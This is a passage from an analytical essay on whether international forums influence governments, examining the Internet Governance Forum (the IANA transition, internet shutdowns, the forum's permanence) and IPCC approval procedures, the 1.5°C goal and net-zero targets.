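Computers need a master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ke, to find a website by its name. ICANN kept this list and other central registries under a contract with the US government. This work is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The US government's role was among the main grievances at the 2005 summit and remained divisive at the forum for years.

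In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its oversight role and asked the internet community to write a transition plan for US approval. The African regional forum discussed the news in July, and in September the global forum in Istanbul added a main session on it to its program. The plan took two years to write. Oversight passed from the US government to the internet community on September 30, 2016, and speakers at the forum were still praising the arrangement in 2022.

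The forum may have helped officials understand one another. A North American government official told Caeiro and colleagues about talking to people casually, sitting in on sessions and putting what people said into policy recommendations. This account is more specific than most of the interviews. Levy called this diagnostic learning, which means learning what other actors want. An interviewee from civil society in Asia doubted that the transition would have happened without the forum, but called the forum only one of the reasons.

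The forum deserves little credit for the decision itself, because the US government had announced it before discussions of a transition plan began. The announcement also came nine months after Edward Snowden started revealing the extent of American surveillance, which had made US oversight harder to defend abroad. ICANN ran the formal planning process, and the US government kept the final say. Caeiro and colleagues partly recognize this by classifying the transition as an indirect effect and the other two cases as direct ones.

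The paper is less careful about what happened afterward. The subject disappeared from the forum's annual report once the transition was complete, and the paper treats this as a sign that everyone accepted the result. But people also stop arguing about things they can no longer change, and there is no evidence that the governments that had wanted intergovernmental control changed their minds.

### Who takes part and who is heard

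Researchers with less of a stake in the forum report more mixed results. According to BTW Media, Nonnecke studied the East Africa Internet Governance Forum using interviews, documents and observation of the 2012 meeting. Nonnecke found that participants gained knowledge, policies spread between countries and governments began to involve other groups in making them. However, states and other participants with more resources had more influence over how the forum framed the issues. Policies could therefore spread because they suited the strongest participants.

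Who attends also depends heavily on where the forum meets. *From fellow travellers to active drivers* (Estherhuysen, 2025) reports that Africans made up 44 percent of participants when Ethiopia hosted in 2022 and 8 percent in Japan the next year. Civil society's share fell from 24 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024, when the meeting was in Saudi Arabia and many organizations had concerns about going. Labels like "civil society" also cover very different groups. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin examined 2,830 civil society organizations that attended between 2006 and 2019 and, according to BTW Media, found that they did not form a single constituency.

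More than half of the participants at each meeting from 2018 to 2023 were newcomers. Caeiro and colleagues rightly present this as a sign of growing reach, but it also weakens the case that recurring meetings help governments build on what they learned before. Most participants have not heard the earlier discussions, and those who have tend to be regulars who had the least need of them.

The UN has long known that the forum's discussions produce few lasting results. In 2012 a working group of its Commission on Science and Technology for Development recommended that the forum produce more tangible outputs while remaining non-binding. The best practice forums began two years later in response. In 2026 Cassa and Esterhuysen still found few mechanisms for getting the forum's ideas into policy. They suggest choosing in advance which decisions to influence, timing the forum's reports to those decisions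 and making someone responsible for delivering them. David Souter, who gave the keynote at their webinar, asked how much effect the forum had on thinking in major governments, the World Bank or the boardrooms of large technology companies.

### Internet shutdowns

Most of the forum's successes came where everyone involved could gain or where the main decision had already been made. Internet shutdowns are a harder test, because discussion would have to stop a government from doing something it wants to do. A shutdown is any deliberate disruption that makes the internet or other electronic communications unusable for a particular population or place, including blocks on major platforms. Governments order shutdowns to hinder protests, hide violence, control elections or prevent cheating in exams.

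Participants have discussed internet shutdowns at the forum for years, and in 2022 the subject was among the ten most common themes. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly count by the campaign group Access Now and its partners, recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. According to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, the same data show shutdowns in 28 countries in 2016. Part of the rise could be due to better detection, since the campaign has grown and measurement tools have improved.

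A second count, the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), shows a less uniform pattern. Shutdowns declined in sub-Saharan Africa, and those linked to protests fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024, even after a partial rebound. But exam-related shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, and there were 59 in 2025. Neither count shows the broad decline one would hope for if discussion had restrained governments.

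Host countries offer a rough check on the forum's influence, since their officials spent months preparing for it and many more of their citizens attended. Up to 2025, 18 countries had hosted at least one in-person meeting. Seven of them appear in Access Now's list of internet shutdowns for 2025: India with 65, Türkiye with 5, Kenya with 3, Ethiopia and Indonesia with 2 each, and Lithuania and Saudi Arabia with 1 each. That is 39 percent of hosts, compared with a little over a quarter of all countries. These figures suggest that hosting gives little protection against shutdowns. The higher rate among hosts does not suggest that hosting does harm, because hosts are not a random sample and many are large countries with more occasions for a shutdown.

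Ethiopia's government shut down the internet in the Tigray region during a civil war, for about 819 days according to the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre. If the shutdown began with the war in November 2020, it was still in force when the forum met in Addis Ababa in late 2022. Yet Estherhuysen reports that hosting the forum influenced Ethiopia's AI policy framework and its data protection law. The study was small, with 22 survey responses and nine interviews across all countries. The forum could still have had this influence, since a government could accept advice on data protection while refusing to discuss a war.

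Lack of information is seldom the problem in such cases. A government that cuts off a region to hide what its army is doing knows that people there will lose contact with the outside world, because that is the purpose. Better evidence about the harm to them won't change its mind unless it cares more about them than about secrecy.

Exam shutdowns are in one way more discouraging for the forum. Almost everyone wants to prevent cheating, so evidence about whether shutdowns work ought to persuade governments. There is a good argument that they work poorly, since students can still cheat with ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces. But Iraq has shut down the internet during national exams every year since 2016, and more countries have taken up the practice.

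Governments may be learning about shutdowns from each other. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre looked at countries with no earlier shutdown in their data. In years after a neighboring country had one, 9.5 percent of them imposed their first, compared with about 1 percent in other years. Neighbors often face the same conflicts and political pressures, so this does not prove imitation. If it is imitation, a neighbor's example has influenced governments more than the forum's arguments have.

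Opponents of shutdowns have had some successes. In 2025 a West African regional court ruled that shutdowns in Senegal had been unlawful, and Bangladesh's authorities proposed a law to ban shutdowns. In December the UN General Assembly urged governments to refrain from them, which Rosson and Anthonio credit to a decade of advocacy in intergovernmental forums. Some of that credit can fairly go to the Internet Governance Forum. But Iran began a nationwide blackout on January 8, 2026, about three weeks after the Assembly adopted the text, and Uganda cut off access during its election the same month. Agreeing to such a text has very few consequences for a government, and some governments seem to have become willing to sign statements against shutdowns without changing their behavior.

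### The decision to make the forum permanent

The same text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), made the forum a permanent part of the UN. The Assembly had renewed the forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. It adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote on December 17. The resolution also calls for a stronger secretariat, more stable funding and closer links with other UN processes.

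The hardest part of the negotiation was deciding who should control the discussion. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that members of the G77, a group of developing countries, worried that governments and companies in richer countries were making decisions that affected them. Late in the talks, delegates discussed a separate segment for governments, which some feared would weaken the forum's open character. They settled on a dialogue among governments that everyone else can also join. Twenty years after Tunis, developing countries still had much the same complaint, which suggests that the forum let them raise it but did not resolve it.

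The evidence available to the delegates came largely from the forum's supporters. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* lists a 20-year review by the UN's science and technology commission and the outcomes of the forum's 2025 meeting among the sources for the text. The delegates also had *Net Effects* and a new impact report by ICANN and the Internet Society. InternetNZ's summary of that report, *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, attributes the growth of African exchange points to ideas shared at the forum and does not mention the donors. The Internet Society acknowledges in *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum* (2026) that it has funded the forum since the beginning.

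DiploFoundation surveyed more than 200 people from 81 countries in the forum's fourth year and warned that it was too soon for firm conclusions. By 2025 there was good evidence that participants valued the forum, and reasonable evidence that it had helped useful ideas spread among people who wanted them. But neither *Net Effects* nor the DiploFoundation study compared governments that took part with similar ones that did not, or recorded what officials believed before and after a meeting. The case for making the forum permanent therefore rested mainly on its low cost, its openness and the loyalty of its participants. Those are respectable reasons to keep it going, but they don't show whether it has ever persuaded a government to give up something it wanted.

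## How governments and scientists agree on an IPCC report

Unlike the Internet Governance Forum, the IPCC asks governments to agree on a text, and they must agree on every sentence of it. The panel has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers for it, as Templeton and Wilkins (2026) explain in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Three working groups write separate reports on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines them.

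The panel completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gap between them has grown from five years to nine. A single working group's report takes about half that time. Work on the 2013 physical science report began in March 2009, according to Hicks and Ward, and involved 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors.

### From outline to final draft

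Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (2013), each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck drew on eight years of observing the panel's sessions and found that governments sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in an outline. Some oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

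Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose among the nominees. The officers must aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and a team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

Outside experts usually get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. The second draft goes to experts and governments, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments properly. Finally, governments comment in writing on the last draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

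The panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once it has accepted the report. Few other dialogues leave such a detailed record of what each government argued and which of its arguments failed. However, the comments are official positions and may differ from what the officials who wrote them believe.

### Standard terms for uncertainty

Authors have to express uncertainty in standard terms. For confidence, they judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement among the studies is low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. These levels have no numbers attached. Where authors can estimate a probability, they use a second scale:

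| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

They can also write "extremely likely" for 95 percent or more.

Fixed terms let readers follow a judgment from one assessment to the next. In 2001 the panel considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It judged that humans were very likely the main cause in 2007, and raised this to extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. Governments, including those of oil-exporting countries, approved each of these statements.

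Delegations can also bargain over the terms because their ranges overlap. A finding with a 95 percent probability is both "very likely" and "likely", so a delegation can ask for the weaker term without asking for a false statement.

### Approval line by line

An approval session usually lasts a week, or two weeks online. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence while the authors respond to their requests from a podium. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in an informal huddle at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which may meet for several days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak.

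Hughes reports in *Politics of Approval* that governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens. Such short notice presumably favors large delegations, and De Pryck found that a small group of countries dominates the discussion.

The procedure is much better at keeping false statements out of the summary than at preventing omissions. In practice, authors can refuse a change, because the panel would face severe criticism if it altered a sentence against their will. When authors and delegates cannot agree, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote. But governments dislike being named there, so they often agree to delete the passage instead. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative only after its authors threatened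 to resign.

Governments accept the full report, which is far longer than the summary, without discussing it line by line. Accepting it means agreeing only that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Authors may then change its content only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes for the governments.

### What approval is meant to achieve

Powerful states, especially the United States, wanted an intergovernmental panel partly to regain control over climate science. In the 1980s, activist-minded scientists had warned about climate change at UN conferences where governments had little say. The panel's leaders later presented government control as a strength. Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the 2007 report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Approval is meant to make it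 hard for a government to dispute in climate negotiations what its own delegates accepted a year earlier, a deliberate use of what Risse called argumentative entrapment.

In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement put in the minutes that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all the findings. At that year's climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Approval did not commit these governments to much, but it may have restrained them somewhat, since they objected to the word "welcome" and did not ask the conference to reject the findings.

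*Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation*, a draft paper by Hai (2021), provides the best quantitative evidence on what delegates do in these sessions. It placed governments and disputed statements on a common scale and found that governments' preferences about the science matched their interests in climate policy. Large polluters, for example, favored statements about the cost of cutting emissions, while vulnerable countries favored statements about the damage from warming. If delegates came mainly to learn, we would expect their preferences to match their interests less closely.

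Hai also found that delegates were more likely to reach a compromise when the science was uncertain. Pairs of countries that settled a dispute with each other over the text agreed more often in later climate negotiations. The effect was large but faded over time. The session may not have caused this, since two governments whose positions were already converging would be more likely to agree both on the text and in later negotiations.

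Hai concludes that some scientific uncertainty helps governments to agree. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty led players to break their pledges, not to make smaller ones. The two findings are compatible, since uncertainty may well help governments sign an agreement while making it harder for them to keep.

### The cuts of April 2014

The clearest example of what a summary can lose during approval comes from the Berlin session that approved the 2014 summary on mitigation. The draft had sorted countries into four income groups and compared their emissions. According to *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014), the comparison attributed most of the historical growth in emissions to industrialized countries. It also showed that their emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly.

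With negotiations over the Paris Agreement under way, industrialized countries disliked the attention to their historical responsibility, and emerging economies did not want to be seen as the main source of new emissions. There were also technical objections, because countries with similar incomes can have very different emissions. The Center for American Progress cites people close to the talks who said Saudi Arabia led the opposition to the income groups. Time ran short, and the delegates removed the material.

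Governments also cut much of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist responsible for the section, published his letter of complaint to the working group's chairs within days. He wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that governments had rewritten or rejected parts of the summary over "five long days (and nights)". He later said in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that they had objected to the deleted text because they found it inconsistent with their positions in the climate negotiations, and that they had not questioned its scientific validity.

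Other authors who took part drew different conclusions. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the chairs, pointed out that the authors had kept the summary consistent with the full report, where the deleted material remained unchanged. The political scientist David Victor agreed that the material remained there but objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years checking. He told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus "are very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors defended approval in *Political implications of data presentation*, arguing that it gives governments some ownership of the summary and that shielding the text from them would make it less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to discuss sensitive material earlier.

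Stavins and Victor had lost text and Edenhofer had helped run the session, so each had a stake in the argument, but they largely agree about what happened. No one has shown that the Berlin summary contained a false statement, but a minister who read only the summary would have missed a finding that mattered for deciding who should cut emissions. De Pryck notes that most government comments make a summary clearer. The serious cuts seem to come where a sentence could weaken a government's position in a negotiation. A comparable passage on AI might sort serious incidents by the country whose companies built the systems.

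Victor and others have proposed drawing more attention to the technical summaries, which governments do not approve line by line, or leaving the most contentious questions to independent bodies. An independent body could choose what to publish, as the International AI Safety Report's writers can, but governments would find its findings easier to ignore.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

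The panel's best-known mistake was in a part of a report that delegates had not gone through line by line. The full 2007 report on impacts contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which glaciologists considered physically implausible. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The panel admitted the error in January 2010. Soon afterward, the panel and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures.

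In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process was successful overall but needed stronger management and closer attention to reviewers' comments. Over the next two years the panel created an executive committee to act between sessions, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and normally limited its chair to one term. It also tightened its guidance on uncertainty and on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and set up a procedure for correcting errors. The rules now require governments to comment on the summary in writing before the approval session, as the council had recommended.

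The panel did not take all of the council's advice. The council recommended that an executive director run the secretariat and that the executive committee include people from outside the panel, but a Secretary still runs the secretariat and the committee has no outside members.

This was simple learning in Nye's sense, since the panel did not reconsider whether governments should approve the text. It is easier here than in most cases to tell what caused the learning, because the panel adopted several specific remedies soon after the council proposed them, although embarrassment over the glacier error surely made the panel more willing.

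More recently the panel has found it harder to revise its own rules, which it is supposed to review every five years. In Bangkok in March 2026, members agreed that the rules worked well but disagreed about how far the review should go, and they postponed it to future sessions "as appropriate".

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The panel elected the leaders of its seventh assessment in July 2023, but its members still have not agreed when to publish the three main reports. Most of the argument is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Some countries want all three reports finished in time for the stocktake, while others want at least one to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters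 of a later date.

Those who want more time argue that a rushed schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The officers chose the authors only in August 2025, so a mid-2028 deadline would give the authors less than three years. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds the complaint that fitting the reports to the stocktake would politicize the science. Countries that favor the mid-2028 deadline reply that a report is much less useful if it comes out after the decisions it was meant to inform. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

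Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules. On the fastest, the reports would be finished in May, July and September 2028, and on the slowest, the last one would be finished in July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase, the experts' part of the review, ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule only the physical science report would be ready for it. The other two would arrive just before the summit.

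The session ended without a decision on the schedule, the sixth in a row to do so. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, because some thought certain proposals favored one schedule. Without a budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. At an online session in early December, the panel agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Its chair, Jim Skea, called this a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The panel postponed the schedule decision again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. It announced that its work could continue, which Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called true but "misleading" because the conditions were very difficult, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports.

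Skea said in April that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule by the end of 2026. If that is right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got it without persuading anyone, because a consensus rule favors whoever is content to wait. But it would be unfair to call all of this obstruction, because in Bangkok Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya, among others, insisted on discussing the schedule after Skea had left it off the agenda. India blamed the panel's leaders for the lack of flexibility.

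The long dispute has also made it harder for small countries to take part. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over time, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. More than 30 African governments warned they would struggle to join the online session in December because of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten joined. Governments that were absent when decisions were made will find it easier to disown them.

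### When a major state leaves

The United States has largely stopped taking part. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials from attending the Hangzhou session. They included NASA's chief scientist, who co-chaired the mitigation group. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC, the UN climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. Under the panel's rules, every country in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is a member, so in practice withdrawing means sending no delegates and no money. The lost money matters because the panel had already been spending more than it received for several years.

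American scientists can still take part because observer organizations may nominate authors. The AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* invites Americans to apply through an alliance of academic institutions. The reports can therefore draw on much of the country's expertise, although the US government will not have approved the summaries.

The loss may matter less now than later, since the 2018 episode suggests that approval did little to bind an unwilling administration. In November 2026 a delegation from Congress told the UN climate conference that it hoped to rebuild American credibility (Berwyn, 2026, *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks*). If a later president rejoins the talks, American negotiators will face summaries that their government had no part in approving, and officials who disagree with a finding will have an easy excuse to dismiss it.

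A government that stays in the IPCC but withholds consent does wider damage than one that leaves, because it can hold up the schedule for everyone. When a government stays away, the others can still approve a summary, and they may even find it easier. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, points out that governments may have to decide the next phase of climate policy without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming is reversible. They could still read the underlying studies, but they would have to argue again about which ones to believe.

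## What governments did after the IPCC reported

The IPCC published its first report in August 1990, and less than two years later governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The panel finished its second report in December 1995, two years before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialized countries. Governments had begun working toward each treaty before they had the report, so this sequence does not show that the reports caused the treaties.

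### The reports of 1990 and 1995

In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the panel to suggest elements for a possible climate convention, so governments were considering a treaty well before the panel's first report. The Assembly opened formal negotiations in December 1990, four months after the report came out. The report probably helped with the timing of the negotiations, but it had less effect on the convention's content. By 1990, according to The Conversation, scientists had identified 2°C of warming as the point where the risk of extensive damage would rise rapidly. The convention commits its members to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but sets no temperature limit. It also contains no binding emissions cuts, largely because the United States would not accept them.

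In Berlin in the spring of 1995, governments decided to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol. The panel's second report cannot have caused that decision, because the panel approved its finding of a "discernible human influence" on the climate months later. The report may have affected what governments were willing to sign. In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C, which DeSmog (2022) describes as the limit's first appearance in politics. The next month the United States said for the first time that it would accept binding targets.

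The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Governments settled on that figure by bargaining, and nothing in the IPCC's report implied it. American officials may well have learned from the report, but the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

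### How the Structured Expert Dialogue worked

The best case for studying the influence of climate science is a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015 called the Structured Expert Dialogue. Governments had failed to agree on the 2°C limit at their Copenhagen conference in 2009. *A new science-policy interface* (Fischlin, 2016) explains that they accepted it a year later in Cancún on condition that they would review it periodically. The first review also had to consider lowering the limit to 1.5°C, and in 2012 governments created the dialogue to supply the review with science. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), some of whose members could lose much of their land to the sea, later said the dialogue had been its idea.

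Zou Ji from China and Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist and IPCC author, facilitated the meetings. Their final report, UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), records who came and what they discussed. Seventy-three experts took part, including thirty from the IPCC and others from bodies such as the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the International Energy Agency. Any government could attend, as could observers. The four sessions ran alongside the regular climate talks, so negotiators were already there.

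Governments submitted written views before the sessions, and the facilitators used them to write guiding questions and choose which experts to invite. Fifty-three experts gave presentations and took questions, and another 20 joined only the discussions. Delegates asked about 260 questions over the 34.5 hours of meetings and received more than 330 answers. Fischlin had wanted presentations to take only a third of the time. They took longer, but discussion still filled more than half, which Fischlin considers critical because delegates needed time for follow-up questions. The organizers broadcast the sessions and published a summary after each one. Some IPCC scientists attended every session.

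The exchanges went into more detail than a summary for policymakers can. Delegates asked, for example, why the IPCC rated the current risk to threatened ecosystems and communities as only "moderate" when many places were already suffering badly. The experts replied that the rating was a global aggregate that hid regional differences. They also said that science alone could not determine what counted as "dangerous", because that required judging which losses were acceptable and to whom.

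Some delegates asked questions they already knew the answers to. At the Lima session in December 2014, several cited a page of the IPCC's report and asked its authors to confirm what it said. They wanted the statement on the record of the climate convention, where they could use it against other governments.

### What the dialogue concluded

The facilitators condensed the discussions into ten messages. In the most important one, they recommended treating the 2°C limit as a "defence line", an upper limit to defend stringently while aiming for less warming. Many governments had previously treated it as a guardrail below which warming was safe. The facilitators called this view inadequate because 0.85°C of warming was already causing harm that many people could not adapt to.

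They were more cautious about 1.5°C. Staying below it might save up to half of the world's coral reefs, keep sea level rise under a meter and leave more room for farmers to adapt. But it would also cost more and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and some of the required policies could make it harder to reduce poverty. According to the tenth message, the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", since few researchers had studied that level of warming, but governments could still take a precautionary route and keep warming "well below 2 °C".

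### Did it bring 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement?

In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming to "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The wording is close to that of the tenth message. Governments had also formally decided in 2011 that the negotiations leading to Paris "shall be informed" by the review, according to a UNFCCC compilation of decisions. Fischlin writes that the dialogue's report served as a basis for the talks, but he helped run the dialogue and so is not a neutral judge.

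The formal link between the dialogue and the Paris conference broke down before it could have any effect. *2013-2015 Review* (Chiew, 2015) describes two weeks of meetings in Bonn in June 2015 where governments argued over whether to pass the dialogue's ten messages on to the conference. The Alliance of Small Island States, the European Union and many others wanted to, but Saudi Arabia and China would accept only a procedural note that the work had taken place. The Saudi delegation argued that an instruction to "report" did not allow anyone to summarize or draw conclusions, and asked for a break to consult lawyers on the meaning of the word. China resisted even though a Chinese national had co-facilitated the dialogue.

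The dispute continued in Paris. ECO's *Unstructured Indecision* (2015), from a newsletter by campaign groups, reports that the group handling the review finished in the first week without reaching a conclusion. *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015) quotes an island negotiator who called that result "completely unacceptable". The French presidency of the conference revived the review on the last day. Its draft decision, UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015), takes note of the ten messages and sets the temperature goal in the same words as the Paris Agreement. But the draft is dated December 12, the day governments adopted the agreement, so the presidency probably copied the goal from a deal ministers had already made.

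Pressure from vulnerable states explains much of that bargain. AOSIS had campaigned for 1.5°C since 2008, and together with the least developed countries it had the support of more than 100 governments before the dialogue began, so the dialogue cannot be why those governments wanted the target. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) also traces the target to a political push within the negotiations, which the IPCC endorsed only later. Some supporters also had a financial motive, because a stricter limit would strengthen their case for compensation if the world exceeded it.

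In Paris, the pressure came partly through a new alliance. The Marshall Islands had brought together about 15 ministers from different regions for informal meetings, and the group grew into a "High-Ambition Coalition" of up to 100 countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). Some participants said it effectively marginalized those outside it. James Fletcher, St Lucia's environment minister at the time, and his science adviser, Bill Hare, give most of the credit to this kind of diplomacy and to French support. In *Why 1.5C matters*, they mention the dialogue as confirming their position.

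In Lima in December 2014, the European Union was still asking for an explicit reference to 2°C. A year later, according to *Is Saudi Arabia The Big Bad Wolf Of The Paris Climate Talks?* (Mandel and Montague, 2015), Germany, France and the United States had all signaled support for mentioning 1.5°C. The dialogue's report came out between those dates, so it could have persuaded these rich countries. But the concession was also a way to win over a hundred allies without taking on much obligation, because the Paris Agreement does not make any country's own emission target legally binding. Only internal papers from before and after the dialogue could show whether officials in Berlin or Washington had changed their minds.

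Even without the dialogue, the vulnerable states would almost certainly have fought for 1.5°C and might have won some mention of it, but the dialogue probably strengthened their position. Opponents could no longer easily call 2°C safe after IPCC authors had spent days explaining why it was not. Saudi Arabia's efforts to keep the findings out of the negotiations suggest that it expected them to matter. The dialogue seems to have worked mainly by giving one side better arguments, and there is little evidence that it taught the other side anything.

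The dialogue had a clearer effect on the scientists. Delegates kept asking about 1.5°C, and experts kept replying that there was little research on it. The Paris decision on the review encouraged scientists to do that research, and the conference asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, although Saudi Arabia questioned whether a special report would add anything.

### The 2018 report and net-zero targets

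The IPCC's special report, published in October 2018, found that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. The report added a date to an idea that was already familiar. Experts had told delegates at the dialogue that stopping warming at any level would eventually require net zero, and the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

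Some laws can be traced to the report in unusual detail. A week after it came out, the British government asked the Climate Change Committee whether to tighten the country's emissions target. The following May, the committee drew heavily on the report in recommending net zero by 2050, and Parliament put that target into law in June 2019. But ministers had announced in April 2018 that they would ask for this advice once the IPCC had reported. They were already inclined to act, and mass climate protests in London in the spring of 2019 added to the pressure. The report seems to have determined the timing and content of the change more than the decision to reconsider the target.

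New Zealand's 2019 law requires a cut of 24 to 47 percent in methane from farming and waste by 2050. The IPCC report gives the same range for farm methane in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, so the target evidently came from there. But the IPCC's range was global and was not a recommendation for any country. Haas and Haas used the term imitation for developing countries' copying of exposure limits for chemicals, and New Zealand's legislators did something close to that. In 2025 a later government decided to lower the target to 14 to 24 percent.

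The link to the report is weaker for the many governments that set net-zero targets later. China chose 2060 and India 2070, both later than the date in the report, so they evidently weighed the science against other considerations. The climate researcher Glen Peters told Drilled that nearly every country and company adopted a net-zero target because having one became the mark of being serious about climate change, and that many are now backing away as they discover how much work meeting it takes. If Peters is right, many of these targets were a response to what Johnston calls social influence, which makes them tactical adjustments.

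The 1.5°C goal has remained in place after many of the ministers who agreed to it left office. In 2025 the International Court of Justice made it central to an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. AOSIS cited the opinion in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), when it became clear that the world would exceed the limit.

### Why some assessments have more influence

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson collected case studies of scientific assessments and asked why some influenced decisions while many did not. They concluded that an assessment is more likely to have influence if its intended users consider it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and took their views and interests into account. Governments can judge these qualities differently, so the same report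 can influence one government but not another. Improving one quality can also damage another. For example, choosing only the most cited scientists for a panel might make its report more credible to the US government but less legitimate to India's.

The Structured Expert Dialogue did well by these standards. Governments' own questions made it relevant, the IPCC's authors gave it credibility, and the facilitators came from a developed and a developing country. Yet some developing countries complained in Bonn that its findings were selective, and Saudi Arabia would not let the text describe the report as "factual". This points to a weakness in the theory, because a government that dislikes a conclusion has a reason to call the process unfair. It is therefore hard to tell whether a government rejected the findings because the process lacked legitimacy or found fault with the process only after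 rejecting them.

Influence can also build too slowly for a study of one report to detect. The Social Learning Group's *Learning to Manage Global Environmental Risks* (2001) traced how nine countries, the European Union and international organizations handled acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change between 1957 and 1992. Over such a period, ideas could pass from scientists to officials and gradually reshape policy through many reports and meetings. That makes it more plausible that the IPCC has had a large cumulative effect, but it also makes the effect of any single report harder to isolate.

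### Targets, emissions and incentives

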